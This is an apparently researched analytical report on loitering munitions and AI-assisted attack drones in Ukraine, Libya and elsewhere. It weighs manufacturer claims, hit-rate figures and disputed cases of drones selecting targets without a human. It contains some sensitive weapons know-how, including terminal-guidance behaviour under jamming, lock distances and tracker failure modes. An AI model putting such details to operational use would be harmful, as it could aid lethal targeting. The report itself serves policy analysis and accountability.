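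All 24 weapons appeared to have some automated navigation. Manufacturers advertised most as needing a person's approval for each attack, and a majority were described, in advertisements or elsewhere, as having a wave-off. At least eight, including both Switchblades, seemed to have software that recognises targets or other objects. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Fourteen could carry a fragmentation warhead, which is designed to hit people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas.

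Bode and Watts conclude that direct human control over each target is a widely accepted principle, but that many of these weapons could probably attack without it. They fear that even where a person approves each target, this control may become "more nominal than meaningful". They want a treaty to require that a person assess each target in real time and to ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions.

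They also argue that longer flights over larger areas make the use of force less predictable. This argument is strong for Harpy but weaker for a weapon with a working video link. The operator may not know at launch what the weapon will hit, but does know before approving the attack. Much of the concern returns if operators approve whatever the software suggests.

The sources limit what the study can establish. Manufacturers have a reason to talk up autonomy to customers and play it down at the United Nations. Press reports can also spread mistakes widely, as they may have done with the KUB, another Russian loitering munition. Many articles said it used AI to recognise targets. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a Kalashnikov Group fact sheet that describes such technology but does not mention the KUB. They still include the KUB among the eight weapons with recognition software, a count they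 describe as unverified.

The entry for the Switchblade 300 also depends on how one interprets AeroVironment's data sheet. According to the company, the operator receives live video and coordinates for "feature/object recognition". Bode and Watts take this to mean that software recognises the objects, but it could equally mean that the operator recognises them by watching the video.

Even a perfect technical description would not include soldiers' orders. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023 that outsiders generally cannot tell from open sources whether a weapon is autonomous, because they cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. The catalogue is therefore best used as a baseline for what manufacturers were offering in early 2023, and is weaker evidence of how soldiers used the weapons.

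Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* describes a larger survey from about the same time, a dataset by the researcher Dan Gettinger of more than 200 one-way attack drones, some no longer in operation. The category includes loitering munitions and weapons that fly straight to a target and explode. Gettinger covers Iranian designs. Bode and Watts left these out because they had too little information about the automation and doubted that weapons such as the Shahed-136, which flies to stored coordinates, were loitering munitions. His dataset is a better guide to how many designs exist, while their smaller catalogue concentrates on what the operator does. The manufacturers' newer announcements are more useful than either for changes since 2023.

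### Latent autonomy

A weapon has latent autonomy if it could choose and attack a target by itself but its software or its users' procedures make it wait for a person. Suppose a program finds a vehicle in the video and labels it a tank. The operator presses a button, then the tracker follows the vehicle and the guidance system steers the aircraft into it. If an engineer removes the step that waits for the button, the same aircraft counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

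AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, said in a January 2023 news report that the technology for a "fully autonomous mission" with Switchblade "pretty much exists today". Bode and Watts treat the remark as a warning, since an army with this ability may eventually use it to gain an advantage.

A later statement from the company suggests that the Switchblades of that time needed new hardware, not just a software change that let them attack. Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025) quotes a representative who said in October 2025 that AeroVironment had increased the processing power in the Switchblade 600 Block 2, "so now we're able to do things like automatic target recognition". The software must also be reliable enough to use without human checks. A program that mislabels one vehicle in ten can still help an operator who checks its suggestions, but it could be disastrous if nobody does.

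Block 2 has moved the weapon closer to operating autonomously. AeroVironment now says that it "autonomously detects and classifies" vehicles, aircraft, ships and people. The company presents this as a way to reduce the operator's workload, and the operator can still wave off an attack. Brian Young, who runs its loitering munitions business, said in Defense Daily's *AV Adds To Switchblade, UAS Product Lines In Pursuit Of Army LASSO* that the new processor provides automatic target recognition, and "aided" recognition when operators are in the loop. That wording leaves room for a version without an operator. Nawabi has since described autonomy as "a spectrum", in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Up Close*. The head of the Australian company DefendTex, by contrast, promised that its Drone40 "will never be autonomous", a commitment that does not appear on the Block 2 product page.

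The US Army has placed a $186 million order for the Switchblade 600 Block 2 and a new version of the 300, according to AeroVironment's *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems* (2026). Defence Leaders' *AeroVironment Secures $51 Million U.S. Army Order for Switchblade 600 Loitering Munitions* reports that more than 20 brigade combat teams have received some version of the 600 since 2025.

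US Directive 3000.09 regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so the Army has some choice about how to use these munitions. The Army's 2022 requirements for live video and a destruct command let the operator intervene, but they do not by themselves make the weapon wait for approval.

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to remove that wait. Nawabi has argued that more autonomy would make electronic countermeasures less effective against the company's weapons. In January 2023 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called loitering munitions without a person in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". A Ukrainian officer, Yaroslav Honchar, said at the time that his side had not yet taken that step.

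### Does the wave-off spare bystanders?

The best argument for these weapons is that the operator can call off an attack after launch. If a family walks into view, a Switchblade operator with a working link can do this until about four seconds before detonation, whereas a mortar crew cannot call back a shell. If the attack goes ahead, the small warhead throws its pellets forwards. Nichols told C4ISRNET that calling off attacks had prevented civilian casualties in Afghanistan on "more than a dozen occasions" when mortars or similar weapons might have caused them.

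The claim is plausible but hard to assess. Nichols ran the programme, and he gave no dates, places or details. He also did not say how many Switchblades soldiers had fired. A 2015 Army award recognised the delivery of more than 4,000, but that is not the number launched.

He also compared Switchblade with two different alternatives. When he credited the wave-off with saving civilians, he assumed that the soldiers would otherwise have fired something less controllable. Elsewhere in the interview he said that Switchblade let troops attack where nearby civilians would have ruled out other weapons. Without Switchblade, those troops might not have attacked at all, in which case the weapon brought a new risk to the civilians, even if a small one. A fair assessment should count both the shells that Switchblade replaced and the extra attacks it made possible.

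Published footage of strikes in Ukraine does little to settle whether operators spare people by calling off attacks. In May 2022 the Ukrainian military released footage of a Switchblade attacking a Russian crew on top of their tank, according to Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*. The footage is evidence that an operator can hit a plainly military target. But armed forces choose which videos to release, and they have more reason to publish a hit than an attack that someone called off. *AeroVironment Switchblade*, a reference entry on the weapon, reports "somewhat mixed results" for the Switchblade 300 in Ukraine but doesn't say whether calling off attacks had spared anyone.

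Russia began using Lancets in large numbers in October 2022, and several videos show soldiers running away just before impact, apparently because they had heard or seen the weapon coming. The soldiers were lawful targets, so their running away gave the operator no reason to abort. But the videos show how quickly a scene can change after a strike is approved, and a civilian could enter it just as quickly. Russian state media also reported that Lancets attacked troops hiding in houses, where an operator watching from above might never see a civilian whose presence was a reason to stop.

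A wave-off is also little use once a weapon is out of control, and a crash in a city can still hurt people. In March 2022 a KUB came down on a tall building in Podil, a historic district in central Kyiv, and set the roof on fire. Bode and Watts think the KUBs found in the city had either malfunctioned or been brought down by Ukrainian electronic warfare.

The US Army could partly answer the question by publishing how many Switchblades its soldiers have launched, how many of those attacks they called off, and why.

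## Handing over the last few hundred metres: target lock on small attack drones

The pilot of a small attack drone needs the radio link most in the last seconds before impact, when a slight steering error means a miss. In Ukraine, that is also when the link is most likely to fail. Both armies place jammers around command bunkers and artillery and on tanks and air defence vehicles, according to *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), for which the New York Times reporter C. J. Chivers visited drone makers and front-line units over 18 months. A jammer's signal becomes about four times stronger each time the drone's distance to it halves, so a drone diving at a tank with a jammer meets rapidly growing noise, while the pilot's signal from several kilometres behind gets no stronger.

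The ground can also block the signal. Over flat land, an antenna four metres high has a clear line to a drone 60 metres up at up to about 35 kilometres away. If the drone descends to two metres, that range shrinks to about 12 kilometres, and trees and hills shorten it further. A pilot can therefore lose contact with a drone just before impact even if nobody is jamming it.

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, wrote that he finished "a bit disillusioned", largely because jamming stopped so many drones. Axe (2026) quotes him in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* and argues that terminal guidance has since largely solved the problem. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks the drone onto a target and an onboard computer steers the last stretch without a radio signal. Pilots can also avoid jamming by controlling the drone through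 a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it. Unlike terminal guidance, this keeps the pilot in control until impact, provided the cable doesn't break.

### A test flight outside Kyiv

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company run by Yaroslav Azhnyuk. Its Lupynis-10-TFL-1 is a cheap quadcopter fitted with the TFL-1 module, which contains a camera and a microcomputer. In combat, the computer takes over for up to the last 500 metres. In the test, the pilot flew a drone without explosives, using a control stick, and selected a car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on his monitor confirmed the lock, he let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car.

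The software combines recognition and tracking. A neural network trained on hours of combat footage labels shapes in the picture as, for example, a tank or a light armoured vehicle. The tracking software then finds the same object in each new frame as it turns and grows larger, and the drone steers towards it. A program can also track an object it has no label for, such as a doorway. A Le Monde report, summarised in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* (Velhan, 2025), lists three modes for the TFL-1: manual tracking, AI targeting, and an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured vehicles.

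The New York Times watched a similar test by NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, whose Underdog module fits other manufacturers' drones. A test pilot moved a cursor over a black SUV, checked a close-up in a small window and selected "pixel lock". The drone dived almost to the windscreen before he took back control and turned it away. He repeated this for half an hour, and the driver's manoeuvres never shook the drone off. Chivers points out that the conditions were easy, since the SUV was slow and alone, in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way.

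### What can change in 20 seconds

The time between lock and impact depends on how fast the gap closes:

Time to impact = distance at lock ÷ closing speed

A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time a running child could cover 80 metres, and someone walking at a normal pace goes about 28 metres, far enough to leave a house and reach a vehicle parked outside.

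If the target is moving, the closing speed differs from the drone's speed. The table assumes the drone flies at a constant 25 metres a second.

| Target when the pilot locks on | Time to impact | Distance the target travels |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, 500 m away | 20 seconds | None |
| Driving towards the drone at 50 km/h, 500 m away | 13 seconds | About 180 m |
| Driving away at 50 km/h, 500 m away | 45 seconds | 625 m |
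| Parked, 1,000 m away | 40 seconds | None |
| Parked, 2,000 m away | 80 seconds | None |

Current equipment can lock on from the longer distances. NORDA's software could do so from 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025, and a newer drone with the TFL-1 can do so from 1,000 metres, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). The newer drone can also follow a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. A drone flying at 25 metres a second would need three minutes to catch that vehicle from 500 metres behind. In that time the vehicle would travel four kilometres and could leave an empty road and enter a village. A faster drone would shorten the chase, but "the last 500 metres" describes only the gap at the moment of lock, and the drone may fly much further on its own.

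The pilot must also decide from further away. With the camera assumed in the earlier Switchblade calculation, a person 500 metres away is two pixels wide. A zoomed window like NORDA's helps, but pilots often depend on a second drone or someone else's report to know who is at the target.

NORDA's test pilot had a working link and broke off every dive, but a Ukrainian pilot lost his link during a strike in 2025. The pilot, whose call sign is Lipa, was attacking a warehouse in the occupied village of Borysivka, where a surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone team. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. Lipa was flying a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He and his navigator checked the building against a map, and he flipped a switch to hand over control. The drone lost its signal during the descent and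 still hit the building, while another drone filmed the strike. If a civilian had walked out after the signal failed, the two men might have seen it on the other drone's video but could not have stopped the attack.

A manufacturer could program the drone to break off its attack when it loses the link, but the jammer would then protect the target again. The Fourth Law instead advertises a night-flying model that continues until it hits the target, even under complete jamming, according to InternetUA's *Лупиніс-10 отримав кодифікацію НАТО* (2026).

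### How much guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the most widely quoted estimate, a success rate of around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The Fourth Law claims a two- to fourfold increase in effectiveness, according to InternetUA, or a two- to fivefold increase in mission success, according to Litnarovych in UNITED24 Media. Counts from soldiers are rarer than these estimates and claims.

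| Weapon | Reported result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with autonomous navigation, in general | 70–80%, against 10–20% without | Officers and manufacturers interviewed by CSIS |
| TFL-1, night version | Over 70% | The Fourth Law |
| TFL-1, trial by a front-line unit | 10 hits from 10 launches | Soldiers, in Le Monde |
| TFL-1, first combat use by the Nemesis brigade | About half of 20 strikes | A pilot, in Le Monde |
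| Bumblebee | Over 70% direct hits | A sales pamphlet |

No independent test supports the higher figures. Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent data on the TFL-1. The soldiers' trial is encouraging but small. A weapon that hits 75 percent of the time would still score ten out of ten in about one of every 18 such trials. The Nemesis result is the most useful because it comes from combat and from people who aren't selling the system, but it covers only 20 strikes, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 27 and 73 percent.

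CSIS also describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits its figures only if unguided drones succeed about 20 percent of the time. If they succeed 10 percent of the time, the gain is at least sevenfold. CSIS's interviewees expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so success does not always mean a precise hit.

Some of the disagreement may come from which drones people count. Suppose gunfire, faults and jamming stop 40 drones out of 100 before the pilot can lock on, and the software guides 80 percent of the other 60 to their targets. The manufacturer can truthfully report a hit rate of 80 percent, while the brigade that launched all 100 sees a rate of 48 percent.

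The benefit of target lock also depends on the pilot. A captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A good pilot may beat the software when the picture is clear but not when it is lost, so the overall gain could still be large. The benefit should be greatest where jamming is heavy or pilots are new. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to a day. That is hardly enough time to learn to tell a military van from a civilian one.

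Even the cautious figures explain why brigades want the module. If it adds 10 percent to the price of a drone, it pays for itself when it raises the hit rate by a tenth, say from 20 to 22 percent.

### From a few thousand drones to a common weapon

According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones. Adoption then accelerated. Velhan reports that around 20 brigades were using the TFL-1 by November 2025, and NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of that year. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units had the Lupynis by October 2026. Delivery figures don't measure how many attacks used the modules, and in December 2025 The New York Times still found that drones under full human control were far more abundant and caused most battlefield wounds.

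*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, reports that Russia also uses drones and missiles that can lock onto a target automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator.

The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Schmidt's venture, now called Perennial Autonomy, previously operated as White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat. It began combat trials of the Bumblebee drone in the winter of 2024–25. Pilots told The New York Times that the drone's software draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles in the video, often before a person notices them. Teams save these drones for important missions. In April 2025, Bumblebees attacked a Russian armoured vehicle that carried a jammer and was covered in protective barriers. The vehicle survived the first hit, and a second drone stopped it.

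Swift Beat's Hornet, a fixed-wing drone with a two-metre wingspan, carries the same kind of guidance much further behind the front. At its advertised cruising speed of 62 miles an hour, it would cover the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Drones of this class began relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys in the spring of 2026, according to Axe. 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026) reports that Ukraine then launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and puts the drone's range at around 200 kilometres.

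France 24 analysed 13 videos of Hornet strikes and found that nine took place more than 80 kilometres behind the front, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Thirteen videos are a tiny and probably flattering sample of all launches, but they do confirm the drone's reach. Roads that far back carry civilian traffic, so pilots have to tell army lorries from other lorries before they lock on, a problem that hardly arises in the emptied villages at the front.

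Russian state media allege that the Hornet's software makes that choice itself and picks out civilian buses. Their source is Dmitry Kuzyakin, head of a Russian drone manufacturer, whom Фещук (2026) interviewed for *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*. Kuzyakin said that a bus, even one full of children, could come under attack because nobody knows what a machine-vision system will do. He gave no example of such a strike, so his remarks are an interested party's warning about what might happen and do not support the article's claim that it already happens. His company examined a downed Bumblebee in 2025 and described it as able to fly without a human pilot.

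### The raid on Russia's airbases

Ukraine's best-known use of fallback guidance was in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 airfield raid by about 100 drones. Ukraine said AI helped the drones find and strike their targets after they lost their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* calls the operation only "probably assisted by AI tools". It is unclear how many drones lost their signal, and therefore how many attacks the software completed.

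The word "find" overstates what the TFL-1 does. Professor had locked onto one car before he let go of the stick. A Spiderweb drone that lost its signal before its pilot had locked onto an aircraft would have had to choose one itself. According to Tan's account in Just Security, the operators had already chosen the groups of targets, so software that picked a bomber from one of those groups would probably still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

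Mistakes are also less likely and less serious at an airfield than in most places. Bombers are large, distinctively shaped and stationary, and if the software picks the wrong one, the target is still a bomber. On a Hornet above a busy road, the same fallback could pick a van, a bus or an ambulance.

### Lost locks, decoys and wrong objects

A tracker can lose its target behind trees or smoke, and CSIS reports trouble with bad weather and with fast-moving or camouflaged targets. The drone's designers decide what it does next. It might continue to the target's last known position, break off, or look for something similar, in which case the software may select a target that no person approved. For example, if a van passes behind a barn and a minibus of the same colour comes out on the other side, the tracker could move its lock to the minibus without any sign to the pilot, who may have no video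 by then.

Decoys mostly work earlier, when the pilot chooses a target. If the pilot locks onto a wooden howitzer, good tracking only guides the drone to the decoy. Recognition software might warn the pilot, but a new decoy may not be in its training data. CSIS says such software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but needs constant retraining on new battlefield images as the enemy adapts.

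People are harder to recognise than vehicles. An engineer told Le Monde that reliable performance was "extremely difficult" to achieve, especially with soldiers on foot and without advanced optics. Recognising a human shape also does not show which side a soldier is on. The Ukrainian company DevDroid, which makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people, told the BBC that it does not offer automatic firing because soldiers on both sides may wear the same uniform. A drone pilot has to identify the soldier's side before locking on, because the tracker will follow soldiers from either side equally well.

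The drone can also hit something on the way. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in the attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, the Russian drone struck a wall before it reached the propane tanks. A drone locked on by a pilot could also hit an obstacle, because the target can be in the centre of the picture without a clear path to it.

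### Does a person still choose the target?

The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the target. That was true of the flight NPR watched, in which Professor picked the car before the computer took over. It was also true of Lipa's warehouse, and Ukrainians who work with the Bumblebee told The New York Times that it needs a person to designate each target.

That choice may still be a formality if automation bias leads a Bumblebee pilot to lock onto whatever the software has framed in green. Records of how long pilots look before locking on and how many suggestions they reject would be better evidence of human control than the manufacturers' claim that a person selects the target.

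The claim also describes current practice more than the limits of the technology. Azhnyuk told NPR that software like his company's lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one autonomously. The TFL-1 is the first step of a five-stage plan that ends in full autonomy, and he told the BBC that soldiers would eventually press a button in a phone app and leave the rest of the mission to the drone. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of the Khartia Brigade said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee's AI helps it pick out a particular target from a whole base and that it can work with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" may refer only to the dive after a lock, as at Borysivka, or to drones that find targets unaided.

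There is less public evidence that a person chooses the target for the Hornet. The statement that Schmidt's engineers had not programmed their weapons for full autonomy dates from December 2025, before the mass attacks on convoys began. Bumblebee teams also download new software from the manufacturer between missions, so a description of these drones from 2025 may be out of date.

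## Drones that choose their own targets: the disputed cases

A drone with target lock attacks the target its pilot picked. Since 2021, UN experts, intelligence officers, drone makers and soldiers have described drones that picked out vehicles or people by themselves. Harpy has long done this with radars, but software that relies on a camera can confuse far more things. The weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge in 2021 that a child in the street doesn't carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints the interview.

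None of these accounts yet proves that a particular drone chose and attacked a target on its own, although the evidence is much stronger for some drones than for others.

### What an investigator would have to show

Proof would need four parts:

- Capability: the drone carried sensors and software that could pick out a target without help.
- Mode: that software was switched on and selecting targets during the flight in question.
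- Attack: the same drone attacked something at a known time and place.
- No operator's choice: nobody had selected that target, either before launch or during the flight.

A drone can fly a whole mission autonomously against a target that a person chose. In May 2025 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mothership" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. He said it could find and strike targets autonomously, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). But Janes reports that before launch, people choose the target, route and method of attack and provide pictures of what to hit.

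An investigator who is fairly sure of each part of a claim that a drone chose and attacked its own target may still be unsure of the whole. In an invented example, there is a 95 percent chance that the drone could choose its own targets. If it could, there is a 60 percent chance that this mode was on. If the mode was on, there is a 90 percent chance that the drone attacked, and if it attacked, a 70 percent chance that no person had chosen the target. The chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 36 percent.

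| Case | Capability | Mode | Attack | No operator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | The manufacturer advertises it | UN experts suggest it; the manufacturer denies it | Probable, but no specific strike | Not shown |
| V2U, Ukraine, 2025 | Likely, from recovered parts | Likely for later drones with no modem | Reported | Not shown for any one strike |
| Saker Scout, Ukraine, 2023 | The company claims it | The company reports small-scale tests | Reported without details | Not shown |
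| Ten-drone test, Ukraine, 2024 | A drone developer claims it | The same developer's word | The same developer's word | The same developer's word |

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. KPBS (2021) reported that it has a manual and an autonomous mode. STM has advertised that the drone's onboard machine-learning software helps it attack moving or stationary vehicles and people.

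On 27 March 2020 the prime minister of Libya's UN-backed government announced an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. In a March 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

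The Panel did not go as far as the news outlets that took this to mean robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. Its list of weapons joins the unmanned aircraft and the autonomous weapons with "or", so a pilot on the ground may have carried out any particular attack on a convoy. The Panel also wrote that the autonomous weapons did not need a link to an operator, but not whether they had one. An operator could have watched the video from a Kargu-2 and chosen its target even if the drone could operate alone.

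The casualties are also uncertain. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* describes an attack on a convoy that caused "significant casualties", and The Verge used the phrase about Haftar's forces. In the Panel's text, the phrase directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air defence systems and seems to refer to them. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at the US military academy at West Point, notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

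STM denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. According to the headline, STM denied the capability itself, which would be a much broader claim and hard to reconcile with the company's advertising. A denial of use is more believable, but STM had a commercial and diplomatic interest in making it and may not have known which mode its customer selected.

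Experts disagreed about this passage. Kallenborn thought the Panel had "heavily" implied that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that a Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute a death to any one weapon.

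McDonald's reading is safer. The Panel's account is good evidence that Kargu-2s were in Libya and some evidence of how their users had set them up. To establish more than that, an investigator would need to link a specific drone to a specific strike and find out what its operator was doing at the time.

### What recovered V2Us show

Much more physical evidence exists about the V2U, a small winged Russian drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, first noticed it in September 2024 at an event in Kazan, Russia, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By June 2025 Russia was using it mainly around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine, and HUR published a description of its parts.

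HUR called the V2U's ability to search for and select targets with AI its "key feature", as Hubina reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). The drone has a Chinese Leetop minicomputer built around an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a compact processor that can run image-recognition software in flight. It carries only one GPS module. It navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to Kohanets in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. The Institute for the Study of War describes what appears to be the same drone as having a laser rangefinder and a drive that holds more than 100 gigabytes.

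These parts show that the V2U could run target-recognition software, but a drone that navigates by matching pictures also needs a camera, a fast computer and plenty of storage, even if it never chooses a target.

The V2U's software would be better evidence of whether it can choose its own targets. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels each by type, such as car or person. If so, the drone very probably has the capability. CSIS adds that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion instead of by type. This is hard to reconcile with the use of YOLOv5, which is designed to sort objects into types, so the description may be partly guesswork.

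How well the software works depends on the target. Calibre Defence considers recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers achievable because they look so different from anything else the drone is likely to see. But both armies use many civilian vehicles near the front, and the software would struggle to tell a van used by soldiers from one used by civilians unless it saw people in uniform getting in.

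The best evidence about the mode comes from the drones' communications equipment. CSIS reports that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the LTE mobile phone network, and HUR indicated that an operator could fly the drone by its camera. The ones intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have steered them or approved their attacks in flight. A crew could still have chosen the target before launch, for instance by storing the coordinates of a depot, and left the onboard computer only to navigate there.

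CSIS also describes a May 2025 attack in which the drones seem to have made a choice. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. If this account is right, the attack comes close to meeting the whole test. It is also alarming, because the software apparently treated a crowd of civilians as a target. But V2Us still had modems in May, before the interceptions of June and July, so an operator may have seen the crowd and redirected the group. It is also impossible to confirm that the drones left their planned route without knowing the plan.

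The drones' behaviour as a group is open to similar doubt. Six or seven V2Us can fly in a staggered formation, and if air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. Their wings are painted with different markings, and CSIS infers that the cameras use these to tell the drones apart. Even if this is correct, being able to keep formation doesn't necessarily mean that the drones can choose their own targets.

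Several publications have reported the V2U's autonomy, but most of their information comes from HUR, Ukrainian soldiers and a few Ukrainian specialists, so the reports don't independently confirm one another. HUR had good reason to identify the drone's parts correctly, since it published them on War&Sanctions, a portal that traces where Russia buys its components. It also had an interest in convincing the countries whose companies made those parts that the drone was dangerous. The Long War Journal was sensibly cautious, calling the drone a significant step forward "if these reports are true".

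It is easier to believe that some Russian V2U drone has chosen its own target than to prove that it happened in a particular strike. The Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian report from mid-2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these new swarm drones a day, and that they needed no operator to authorise the final strike. At 40 a day, Russia would launch about 1,200 a month, and if the software chose the target on one flight in a hundred, there would be 12 such attacks. If crews always set the target in advance, there would be none.

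In 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya, a much cheaper Russian attack drone, with a computer setup previously found only on the V2U. Ordinary Molniyas have a simple target lock and need an operator to designate the target. This one, he wrote, "had only a camera and a computer". He predicted that navigation, target acquisition and attack "will become fully autonomous". TechRadar, which reported the find, noted that it had not been independently confirmed.

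### How CSIS can call the V2U fully autonomous and also say that nobody has full autonomy

CSIS's July 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous V2U drone". But it later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. In one place, CSIS's longer study of the Russian drone industry says only that Russia has "likely" fielded such a system, and it describes the overall result as short of comprehensive autonomy.

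The statements are consistent if "end-to-end" means much more than selecting and engaging a target. CSIS describes a drone with genuine autonomy as one that would receive a goal and work out the rest, including its route, its target and how to strike. A V2U that flew a stored route and attacked the first lorry it recognised would not meet that description, but it would still be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive because no person selected the lorry.

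That explains the wording. "Fully autonomous" is a reasonable description of what a V2U without a modem may be able to do, but no one has shown it operating that way.

Euromaidan Press has also published conflicting conclusions. Its article *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* says that the drone strikes without human intervention. Another of its articles, *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, draws on more than a dozen interviews and says that no drone can yet navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. The interviewees disagreed on this. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, said the automatic decision-making component was "still missing".

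Part of the disagreement is probably about reliability. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. An army could send such a drone out alone and accept that it will often find nothing. The drone would have the capability that the four-part test requires, even though an engineer might fairly say that the problem is still unsolved.

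### Ukrainian claims, from Saker Scout to autumn 2026

Ukraine's Saker Scout came to public attention in September 2023, when the defence ministry approved it for use. According to the official account, relayed by Euromaidan Press (2023), its software recognises enemy equipment, records the coordinates and sends them to a command post, where people decide what to do. Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artifiicial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* describes a reconnaissance drone that works with separate attack drones, which receive the coordinates it finds. A person at the command post or at the attack drone's controls can decide whether to attack.

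A few weeks later, the Scout's manufacturer, Saker, described the drone differently. New Scientist reported that it could also carry three kilograms of explosives up to 12 kilometres and attack by itself, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered autonomous attack drone*. Saker said the software could identify 64 types of military object and confirmed that it was testing the autonomous mode on a "small scale". New Scientist called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot".

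"Confirmed" is too strong, because Saker was vouching for its own product and the report included no confirmed casualties. But a company that was only boasting might have claimed more than a small trial, so Saker's statement is decent evidence that the autonomous mode existed and that someone had switched it on. To verify that a drone chose its own target, an outsider would still need the date and place of a strike, the target, and some record that no operator had selected the target first.

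The boldest Ukrainian claim emerged in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that in a trial about two years earlier, ten drones had gone into a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in the east. The drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers (Small Wars Journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, 2026). If true, his account would satisfy every part of the test.

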